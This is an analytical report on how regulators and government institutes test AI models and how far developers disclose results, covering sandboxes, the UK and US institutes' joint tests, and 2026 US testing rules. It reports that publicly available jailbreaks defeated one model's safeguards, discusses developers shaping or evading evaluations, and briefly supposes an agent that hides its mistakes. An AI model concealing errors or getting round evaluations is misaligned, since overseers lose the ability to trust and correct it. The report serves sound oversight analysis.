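Before the ICO opened its sandbox, CIPL (2018), a think tank funded by companies, told it that organisations would worry about commercial confidentiality and enforcement. The two sandboxes address the worry about enforcement by offering regulatory comfort, but their exit reports can make organisations more worried about confidentiality.

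In a hypothetical example, a firm discovers that it trained its software on photographs it had no right to use. If it stays silent, there is a one-in-ten chance that the regulator will find out and fine it £1 million, so silence costs £100,000 on average. If it confesses without protection, it expects a fine of £300,000, so it stays silent. With regulatory comfort, confession costs only the £50,000 needed to delete the photographs and retrain the software, so the firm confesses. But if the exit report mentions the episode and the firm loses £80,000 of business as a result, confession costs £130,000 and silence is cheaper again.

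The regulator can respond by punishing concealment more heavily. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a £1.5 million fine raises the average cost of hiding a problem to £150,000, and the firm discloses it even though the report will be public. The ICO's warning about withheld information also discourages concealment, but much less so if discovery is unlikely. At a one-in-twenty chance, the average cost is only £75,000.

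Protection from enforcement can also make firms careless. A firm that expects to pay £50,000 if a problem emerges will not spend £60,000 on checking its photographs beforehand. To prevent this, the ICO protects only inadvertent breaches and considers whether the firm had tried to identify risks. According to its *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*, the protection also depends on a cooperative dialogue. Datatilsynet's broader assurance is easier for a nervous applicant to understand, but Agenda Kaupang mentions no such conditions.

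Publication has benefits besides keeping participants honest. Officials at the Norwegian ministries wanted all results to be public so that participants would not gain an unfair advantage over competitors. Datatilsynet's staff feared that without wide publication they would in practice be offering free consultancy to a few organisations. Some private firms welcomed the publicity. Agenda Kaupang recommended more technical depth in the exit reports so that other developers could apply the lessons. It did not consider whether participants would reveal less if they expected more detail to be published.

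Even information that the ICO leaves out of an exit report may not stay private. The ICO is subject to freedom-of-information law and makes the final decision on what to release. It can also pass confidential material to other regulators, for example to check claims in an application. The ICO has released a redacted copy of a sandbox letter involving Britain's Gambling Commission.

The ICO's terms allow it to use what participants reveal, including confidential information, in anonymised guidance. Other firms can then learn from a mistake without finding out who made it. Anonymising works best if many companies make similar products. If only one airport is testing facial recognition at its boarding gates, readers could easily identify it even without its name.

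## The first government tests of frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025

Sandbox regulators mostly rely on what firms tell them. The government institutes that began testing frontier AI models in 2023 run their own tests, so a developer cannot hide a bad result by leaving it out of a report. But the developer still has a lot of control over the institutes' access to the model. Between 2023 and 2025, some developers released models without an early test by the British institute, and one supplied an unfinished copy with technical faults. It is much less clear whether any of these developers meant to shape the results.

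### What the companies promised

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to give the government access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The next month Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated those words with the companies but had not settled the technical details, so the phrase could mean a full copy of a model on a government computer or just a link to a model running on the company's machines.

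The government first asked for the models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The companies refused because weights are their most valuable property, and if they gave them to one government, others would ask too. Officials then concluded that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface and dropped the request.

Another problem was that a company's staff could watch tests run through its computers. Some researchers worried that a developer who knew the questions could adjust its model to pass them while leaving the dangerous behaviour in place. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed not to enter classified information. They could instead ask about a harmless virus that required the same skills as a dangerous one. The institute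 would struggle to confirm from outside that the companies were obeying the ban on logs.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies issued a statement on testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Google DeepMind, "recognised the importance" of working with governments to test the next generation of models. None committed to submitting a model to the UK institute. The governments saw a growing role for themselves in external evaluations of models "developed within their countries", but most of the companies were American.

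The statement did not oblige the companies to give their next models to British testers. Anyone who read only the UK government's press release would have expected them to, because it described the statement as an agreed "plan" to test models before and after release.

### Who had given access by spring 2024

By April 2024, Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given the UK institute a model before release, according to a Politico report summarised in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it first.

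Google DeepMind had shared Gemini Ultra with the institute. Two people who knew about the test told TIME it had found no significant new risks. The institute did not announce this result, so the public could not see that the only company known to have cooperated had also done reasonably well.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a practical explanation for the missing tests: "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." In February 2024 Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were already pressing the institute, then three months old, to explain how long testing would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short news item about a Financial Times report. A developer with a launch date would have found it hard to plan around a test of unknown length, although it could have used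 the uncertainty as an excuse to avoid testing.

How far the companies broke their word depends on what each had promised. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to early access at a meeting in Downing Street. Their promise came with no deadlines or list of models, but launching a model without giving any access is still difficult to reconcile with it. Meta's chief executive was not one of the three company heads at that meeting, and the Bletchley statement did not commit Meta to anything so specific.

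Nothing public suggests that any of these companies stayed away because it expected a bad result. Anthropic gave the institute its next leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before releasing it in June 2024, which suggests that practical obstacles had mattered. That was one of two pre-release tests the institute had completed when Perrigo profiled Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, later that year.

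### The American agreements of August 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for giving the institute access to "major new models" before and after release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

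In its announcement, NIST did not include the text of either agreement. It also did not explain what made a model "major", how many days of access the institute would get or whether a company had to supply the final version. It did not mention any duty to share internal test results or to report later changes to a model.

Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that supplies a model late or in poor condition has broken its agreement. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) notes that the agreements were not legally binding, so the US institute could not have enforced them in court anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

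### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published two joint test reports, the first on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second on OpenAI's o1. The institutes worked together on methods but each ran its own tests, and they gave each company their findings before it released the model.

For many tasks, the institutes turned the model into an agent, a program that uses software tools step by step to reach a goal. In one American test, the agent tried to break into practice systems and find a hidden piece of text. It had ten attempts at each challenge, and in the o1 test each attempt could use up to 100 messages. For comparison, the institutes ran the same tasks on older models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

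The scores are now only of historical interest, because models have improved so much since. The table gives the best score of any comparison model in brackets.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Results published | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Areas tested | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
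| Time available | "Limited period", length not given | "Limited period", length not given |
| Version supplied | A pre-deployment version | An early version without all the final safeguards |
| Hacking, US test (40 public challenges) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Improving AI models, US test | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, UK test | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |

In biology, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most sets of multiple-choice questions, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the American testers gave it specialist software. The same testers found o1 broadly comparable with the older models. The UK institute also tested both models in biology but did not publish its findings. The institute, rather than the companies, withheld them, and it had an obvious security reason because the tests concerned help with dangerous biology.

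The worst result for either company was on Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers could also routinely get round the safeguards, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. Anthropic had given the institutes a model whose safeguards they could defeat, and they published this result four weeks after the model's release.

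Many of the differences in the table are small. Sonnet's deficit of 2.5 points on the 40 hacking challenges is a difference of one challenge. The o1 model solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But with only 40 challenges, a score of 45 per cent has a standard error of about eight points.

One o1 result is also uncertain because the two published versions disagree. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported in their technical report that o1 solved 46 per cent of the British apprentice-level hacking tasks, the same as the best comparison model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives o1's score as 36 per cent. Sonnet had scored 36 per cent on these tasks a month earlier, and the o1 summary still calls o1 "the upgraded model" in one place, so someone may have copied the number from the Sonnet summary.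 An accidental error like this can change a published result by more than many of the differences the tests were meant to detect.

The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that either model was safe to release. They expected users to find better ways of drawing out the models' abilities, because users would have more time. They also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the same tasks. An attacker with a bigger budget could have made more attempts, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

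Neither company chose or ran the tests, so these results are harder for a developer to shape than the figures Upstart calculated for the consumer finance bureau. The institutes still lacked some kinds of access. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments could only be done at the companies, at least with the access the institute had then. The UK institute also lacked the infrastructure and some of the expertise to study a model's weights.

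### Why the tested version matters

OpenAI's early copy of o1 often made mistakes when using software tools or answering in a set format. The institutes rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after the full set of tests, so they made more changes and ran the full set again. Working around a faulty copy's errors can therefore use up part of a short testing period. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher on many of the tests.

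Small faults can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose an agent must complete 20 steps and cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it will finish about 67 per cent of its tasks. If a formatting fault reduces that rate to 93 per cent, the agent will finish only about 23 per cent. Testers who had only the faulty copy might conclude that the model was poor at hacking, even though the developer could fix the fault a week later.

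Safeguards can hide a model's abilities too. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses to attempt half of those 60. Testers who use the version with safeguards will record a score of 30, while a criminal with a working jailbreak may get close to 60. The Sonnet test suggests that such a jailbreak would have been easy to find. The UK institute asks for a version with reduced safeguards for this reason.

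OpenAI supplied o1 without all the safeguards planned for its release. That may have helped the institutes measure what the model could do, but it prevented them from judging how well the finished product would refuse dangerous requests. They reported no safeguard tests for o1.

For Sonnet, the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) does not establish whether the tested and released copies were identical. The institutes described the tested copy as a pre-deployment version and warned that an updated version might produce different results. But they also identified it by the exact name under which Anthropic's customers could use it. They gave two dates for its release, 22 October and 10 October.

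Comparing scores would not prove a switch of version either, because scores can change even when the model does not. Sonnet scored 57 per cent on the American test of skill at improving AI models. A month later, no comparison model scored above 49 per cent on what appears to be the same test, although the institutes listed Sonnet among the comparison models. If they included Sonnet in that test, its score fell by at least eight points. Differences in the agent's design could explain the drop. A tester would have to rule out changes in its own methods before attributing a similar gap to a switch of version.

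A developer could make its model look safer by giving testers a weak copy, but OpenAI had an ordinary reason to supply an imperfect one, since it was still finishing the model. The institutes also knew about the faults and published them. OpenAI would have misled them only if it had withheld a better copy that it could have supplied, or kept quiet about important faults it knew of, and nothing in the reports suggests that it did either.

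The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and resemble the model that the company plans to release. This would give testers more time but increase the risk that their results would not apply to the released model, and the institute acknowledged that nobody had settled how to define "sufficiently similar". It also wanted to retest models after significant updates or when they gained new tools, such as web search, because a model can become more capable after its release.

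### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to publish information about their models' abilities and risks, and to say whether outside bodies, such as government institutes, had taken part in testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

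On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said that Google regarded the release as "experimental", had already run safety tests and would publish a card when it launched the production version. But days earlier Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, saying that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME later recounted. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that Google also did not answer direct questions from the magazine Fortune about whether the UK institute had tested the model.

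Google published the short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. In it, the company said it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available, and a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Google now mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

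Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested two explanations for the thin first card. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or it might have finished them but adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported both possibilities in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, along with Google's reply that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Doshi's account fits the second explanation, although it comes from Google itself.

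On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments, in an open letter organised by PauseAI. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety results on a fixed timetable, and to name the government bodies and other testers, with dates. According to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, Google had clearly broken its promise by not stating whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked. PauseAI was more cautious about the late report, which it thought violated the "spirit" of another commitment.

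Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments. It told reporters that its models underwent rigorous checks by the UK institute and other outside testers "as part of our development process", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March. But *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quoted the "no exception" statement without dating the British test, so a reader could easily assume that the test took place before the release.

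Both statements can be true. Google kept developing the model after March, so the institute may have tested it before the final version came out. But the first statement alone gives a more favourable impression than the two together. This is a small example of selective disclosure to the public, whether or not Google intended it. The first statement could not have misled the institute, which knew when it had received the model.

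The late model card is a stronger case of withholding. If Doshi was right that the tests were complete, Google had results in March that it did not publish in detail for more than a month. But the published results were not alarming, which makes it less likely that Google delayed them to hide bad news. A company rushing to release a competitive product and less concerned about paperwork would probably have done much the same.

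Other developers also published late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool and chose not to publish one for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. When the parliamentarians wrote their letter, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. PauseAI's British director said the group had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. The dispute is therefore better evidence of weak commitments across the industry than of unusual secrecy at Google.

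Google may also have hesitated to name the UK institute because the British government treats such information as sensitive. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked which other companies had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security concerns (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Developers had promised in Seoul to explain how governments were involved in testing, but the government would not confirm which models it had received. The policy may protect real secrets, but it also makes it harder for the public to see which companies don't give the institute access.

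### Deeper access in 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each said it had given both institutes deeper access than before and had fixed flaws the testers found. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. CEPA also says the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested.

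These findings are good evidence that outside testers can discover problems a developer has missed or underestimated. They also count against the idea that companies show the institutes only what makes them look good. OpenAI gave the UK institute enough access to find serious weaknesses in its most important product of the year, and left its own staff enough time to fix them.

The companies' public accounts are weaker evidence of how much the institutes saw. A developer risks little harm to its reputation by describing a flaw it has fixed, and may even benefit. It has much less reason to describe a flaw it left in place or a request for access it refused. To judge how complete such an account is, a reader would need to know how many flaws testers reported, how many remained at release, and what the testers asked for but did not get. The UK institute could supply this information, but it often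 withholds its results and whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

Irving told TIME that the institute also wanted to preserve its relations with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". In July 2026, an expert made a similar point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), saying that testers "have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily. Testers in that position may hesitate to complain publicly about a late or faulty copy of a model, so the absence of public complaints about a company does not prove that it cooperated fully.

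Closer cooperation can help testers ask better questions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would share more of its models, data and ideas with the UK institute and the two would publish joint research. The institute may learn much more about how the models work, but it will have more to lose if the company withdraws.

If testers find a weakness before release and the developer repairs it, the released model is not exactly the one they tested, and the repair may fail or cause a new fault. Early access gives the developer time to make repairs, but only a second test can show whether they worked. The testers would then need to know that the copy they are testing is the one the public will get, which is a separate technical problem.

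## Testing agreements in the United States and Britain in 2026

The American institute had testing agreements with two developers in 2024, and its successor, CAISI, had agreements with five by May 2026. Over the next few months the US government created a second review of new models under unpublished rules, made Anthropic withdraw two models, and asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Developers now had more to lose from a bad result than when the two institutes published their joint tests in 2024, and outsiders had less information to judge whether developers were candid.

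### CAISI's agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These build on earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models.

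A few of the terms are public. CAISI can test models before and after release, evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. In 2023, British testers worked through the companies' own systems and agreed not to enter classified information. On a secure government system, testers could ask questions that involve such information with less risk that company staff would see them.

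As in 2024, NIST did not publish the agreements themselves. Its announcement mentions no minimum period of access and no requirement for developers to supply the final version or their own test results, though the full texts may be stricter. The agreements "support information-sharing", which could include internal results, but the phrase does not oblige a company to share any particular result. If a developer's staff found that a model could plan an attack on a water company, and CAISI's testers, with less time, did not, the public terms would not require the developer to tell CAISI.

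The figure of 40 evaluations is little help in judging how complete CAISI's access is, because the announcement does not list the models or the dates. CAISI might have tested nearly every important release, or a few models many times.

Officials told CAISI to take down the May announcement shortly after it went up, while the White House worked out an executive order on AI, according to a person quoted in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026). By June the administration had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Such reports can also show how well a developer cooperated. The public knows that OpenAI supplied a faulty early copy of o1 in 2024 only because the two institutes disclosed it with their results.

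### The June executive order

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", meaning organisations that get the model early. The order does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models.

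A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Britain's AISI needs two to four weeks for its automated and standard manual tests together, so 14 days would have been enough only for the fastest testing. The 30-day maximum is long enough for the tests but leaves little time to fix a fault and test again, and a developer can offer less.

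Developers start the process by asking whether a model under development is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Secrecy makes selective testing harder because a developer cannot test a model in advance on questions it has never seen. However, officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could weaken this protection.

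The benchmark measures only hacking, so a developer with a worrying result in biology could pass through this part of the process without mentioning it. The order also provides for access to the model itself but does not mention the developer's own test records. It gives CAISI no role, although the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, is among the officials the agencies must consult.

### A framework that companies had to remember

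On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then presented the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. The companies are essentially relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

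Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. One person described the definition to Axios as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who uses it.

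Officials also urged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes it less likely that a developer will supply an unfinished copy, as OpenAI did with o1. But if testers see a model only when it is nearly ready for release, the developer has less time to fix the problems they find and a stronger commercial reason not to.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer could therefore avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, although it would lose control over the model and probably much of the income from it.

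A company that cannot keep a copy of the rules may break them by accident. If the framework requires developers to report any change to a model during the review and one fails to do so, officials would struggle to tell whether it was hiding the change or had forgotten the rule. Companies that officials did not brief may stay out because they know too little about the framework, as people in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). In that case, their absence would not be evidence that they have something to hide.

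### The refusal to publish the framework

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework by 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had asked four agencies for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis. It sued them on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus's (2026) *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* showed that the first release, of 132 pages, was almost entirely redacted.

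The government reached an agreement with the group later that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November. *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reports that the office withheld 30 records, totalling 60 pages, citing national security.

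Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the framework appears to be unclassified. The June order calls for a classified benchmark but not a classified framework, and officials had already shown the framework to private companies. The memorandum also quotes a White House official who told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The memorandum presents one side's case, and the withheld records may contain more than the framework's text.

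### Why a bad result became more expensive

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Protect Democracy says the company had 90 minutes to comply. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls this a nineteen-day shutdown.

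Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the result as a licensing system in practice. In the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but a company that has watched the government shut down a rival's models will find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" request. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, likewise sees "a licensing system in disguise". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, lists what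 remains unknown, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

The administration rejects this description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reprinted by ChinaTechNews). The June order also disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer deciding how much to disclose will care less about the legal label than about whether a bad result could stop a launch, and after June developers had good reason to think it could.

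A developer may be tempted to hide bad results to avoid delay, but it could be punished for hiding them, which gives it a reason to disclose them. As in the earlier example of the firm that used photographs unlawfully, the better choice for the developer depends largely on how likely it is to be caught.

The government's own tests affect the chance that officials will discover what a firm hides. Hiding a hacking ability is risky, because officials test for it themselves, often on versions with few safeguards. They are less likely to discover a fault that appears only after weeks of use inside the company, such as an agent that occasionally conceals its mistakes. More serious consequences for a bad result therefore discourage candid disclosure most where officials depend on the developer's own records.

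Punishment also encourages candour only if candid firms can expect better treatment. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic said that it had worked with officials to test the model and had been assured that it was safe. The government then acted on verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. If this account is right, Anthropic cooperated and lost access to its market anyway. The government may have learned something new after the tests, but its letter gave no details of the security concern. Other developers could not tell from the episode what Anthropic should have done differently.

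Until then, disclosing an alarming ability could help a developer by advertising how powerful its product was. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that leading companies have "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities" as well as good reasons to raise alarms. The Center for American Progress traces the June order to Anthropic's announcement in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking skills. A company that expects a similar announcement to lead to another order might describe its next model more modestly.

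The events of June probably gave developers more reason to share evidence selectively than to disclose it fully, except where the government can run the test itself. Everyone could see the threat of delay, but no published rule specified which results developers had to share or what would happen if they did not. Companies still want to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and a developer that officials caught hiding a dangerous result would lose that goodwill. No public evidence shows that any developer withheld an unfavourable result from CAISI in 2026.

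On 9 October, the United States moved closer to requiring AI developers to report bad news when Trump's new AI task force said that they must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). This would presumably cover an agent that broke into another company's computers, but probably not a poor score in an internal test, even one showing that such a break-in was likely.

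### Washington and the British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had finished testing them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI、Anthropic被要求在完成白宫测试之前不能* (2026), a Chinese news flash. The companies had to choose between refusing AISI, a government tester that had previously been given early access, and displeasing the White House.

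The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This reason is plausible if a model is good at finding software flaws, since every additional copy or user could increase the risk of a leak before officials have fixed those flaws. But AISI belongs to a close ally and already handles sensitive material under government security procedures. Stan (2026) quoted a blunter explanation, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

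On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times reported that neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded when Reuters asked about this.

Outsiders have much less reason to suspect bad news from a missing test when the developer's own government has asked it to wait. Such a request could also give an excuse to a developer that wanted to avoid the test anyway. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The White House request could explain the second refusal, but does not by itself explain the first.

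Even a temporary restriction can prevent AISI from testing a model before release, if American officials use their full 30 days and the developer launches the next day. The framework did not clearly solve this problem, because it remained uncertain whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The British government did not respond to Axios' questions about this, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

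Losing a second tester can matter even if the first is competent. If each institute independently has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, one institute alone will miss it 40 per cent of the time, but both will miss it only 16 per cent of the time. The benefit of a second tester is smaller if the institutes use similar tests or share blind spots.

### The case for secrecy and its limits

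Some details of pre-release reviews have to stay secret. A published benchmark would show foreign governments which hacking skills American officials consider most dangerous, and a detailed report might reveal unrepaired flaws in software. As in a sandbox, confidentiality can also make companies more candid. In a critical article on the framework, Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

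But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how developers behave. They cannot find out which models the government reviewed under the framework, whether it had the version that later went on sale, or whether the developer shared its own results. If someone finds a flaw after launch, outsiders cannot tell whether the company hid it, the testers missed it, or officials knew and raised no objection. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar point in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, saying "we wouldn't know" if companies were testing harmful abilities or governments were using them.

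The government's own conduct is equally hard to check. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly grants early access to one political party's national committee and refuses it to the other's. An administration could also hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. A developer that expects unequal treatment has another reason to be guarded, because officials might use a bad result for something other than judging safety.

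Security is a much stronger reason to withhold test questions and unrepaired flaws than to withhold the rules of the review. The 30-day limit has been public since June. Officials could publish the framework without its technical thresholds. After each launch, they could also state how many days they had with the model, whether they tested the released version and whether the developer handed over its internal results. An attacker would learn little from those facts, but outsiders could tell a slow government review from a late submission by the developer.

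## Duties to disclose in the EU AI Act and US state law

The US government reviews new models under rules it has refused to publish, while the European Union, California and New York set their requirements for AI developers in public laws, with fines for misleading officials. In the EU, a firm risks such a fine mostly when it answers a question, so officials need to know what to ask. California requires developers to report some information without being asked, but mainly about catastrophic risks.

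### The EU's sandbox rules

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act cover sandboxes. The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to open at least one each. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The amended text, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, extends the deadline to 2 August 2027 and lets member states join an existing sandbox instead. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI models, may also open an EU-level sandbox for some systems.

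A few countries started early. Denmark opened a sandbox for AI projects in 2024, and Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025. The Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used in recruitment or lending.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* requires the Commission to adopt common rules so that national sandboxes do not drift apart. These rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, EDPS (2026), commented on them. Landa-Oregi and colleagues relay a concern of the European Parliament that uneven national capacities could lead firms to pick the less strict sandboxes. A firm that knows its product has a weakness could apply wherever officials are least likely to find it.

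Under the draft rules, the firm and the national authority must first agree a plan that sets out the project's objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, according to *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Only systems that are not yet on the market, or that are undergoing significant changes, would be eligible. Neither CADE nor the FCA's application guide mentions a requirement for firms to list the tests they ran before applying.

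The supervising authority looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a serious risk emerges that nobody can reduce, the authority can suspend the tests or end the firm's participation, and must inform the AI Office. If the system uses personal data, the data-protection authority takes part too.

Article 59 lets firms reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop AI that serves a public interest, such as health or transport. They must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and log what they do with it. They must also keep a complete description of how they trained and tested the system, together with the test results. An authority that suspected selective testing could ask for this file. These conditions apply only to firms that rely on Article 59 to reuse data.

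When a firm finishes the programme, the authority issues an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can show both documents to market surveillance authorities and to notified bodies, which certify some high-risk products. These authorities and bodies must take the documents "positively into account", although neither document is a certificate of conformity.

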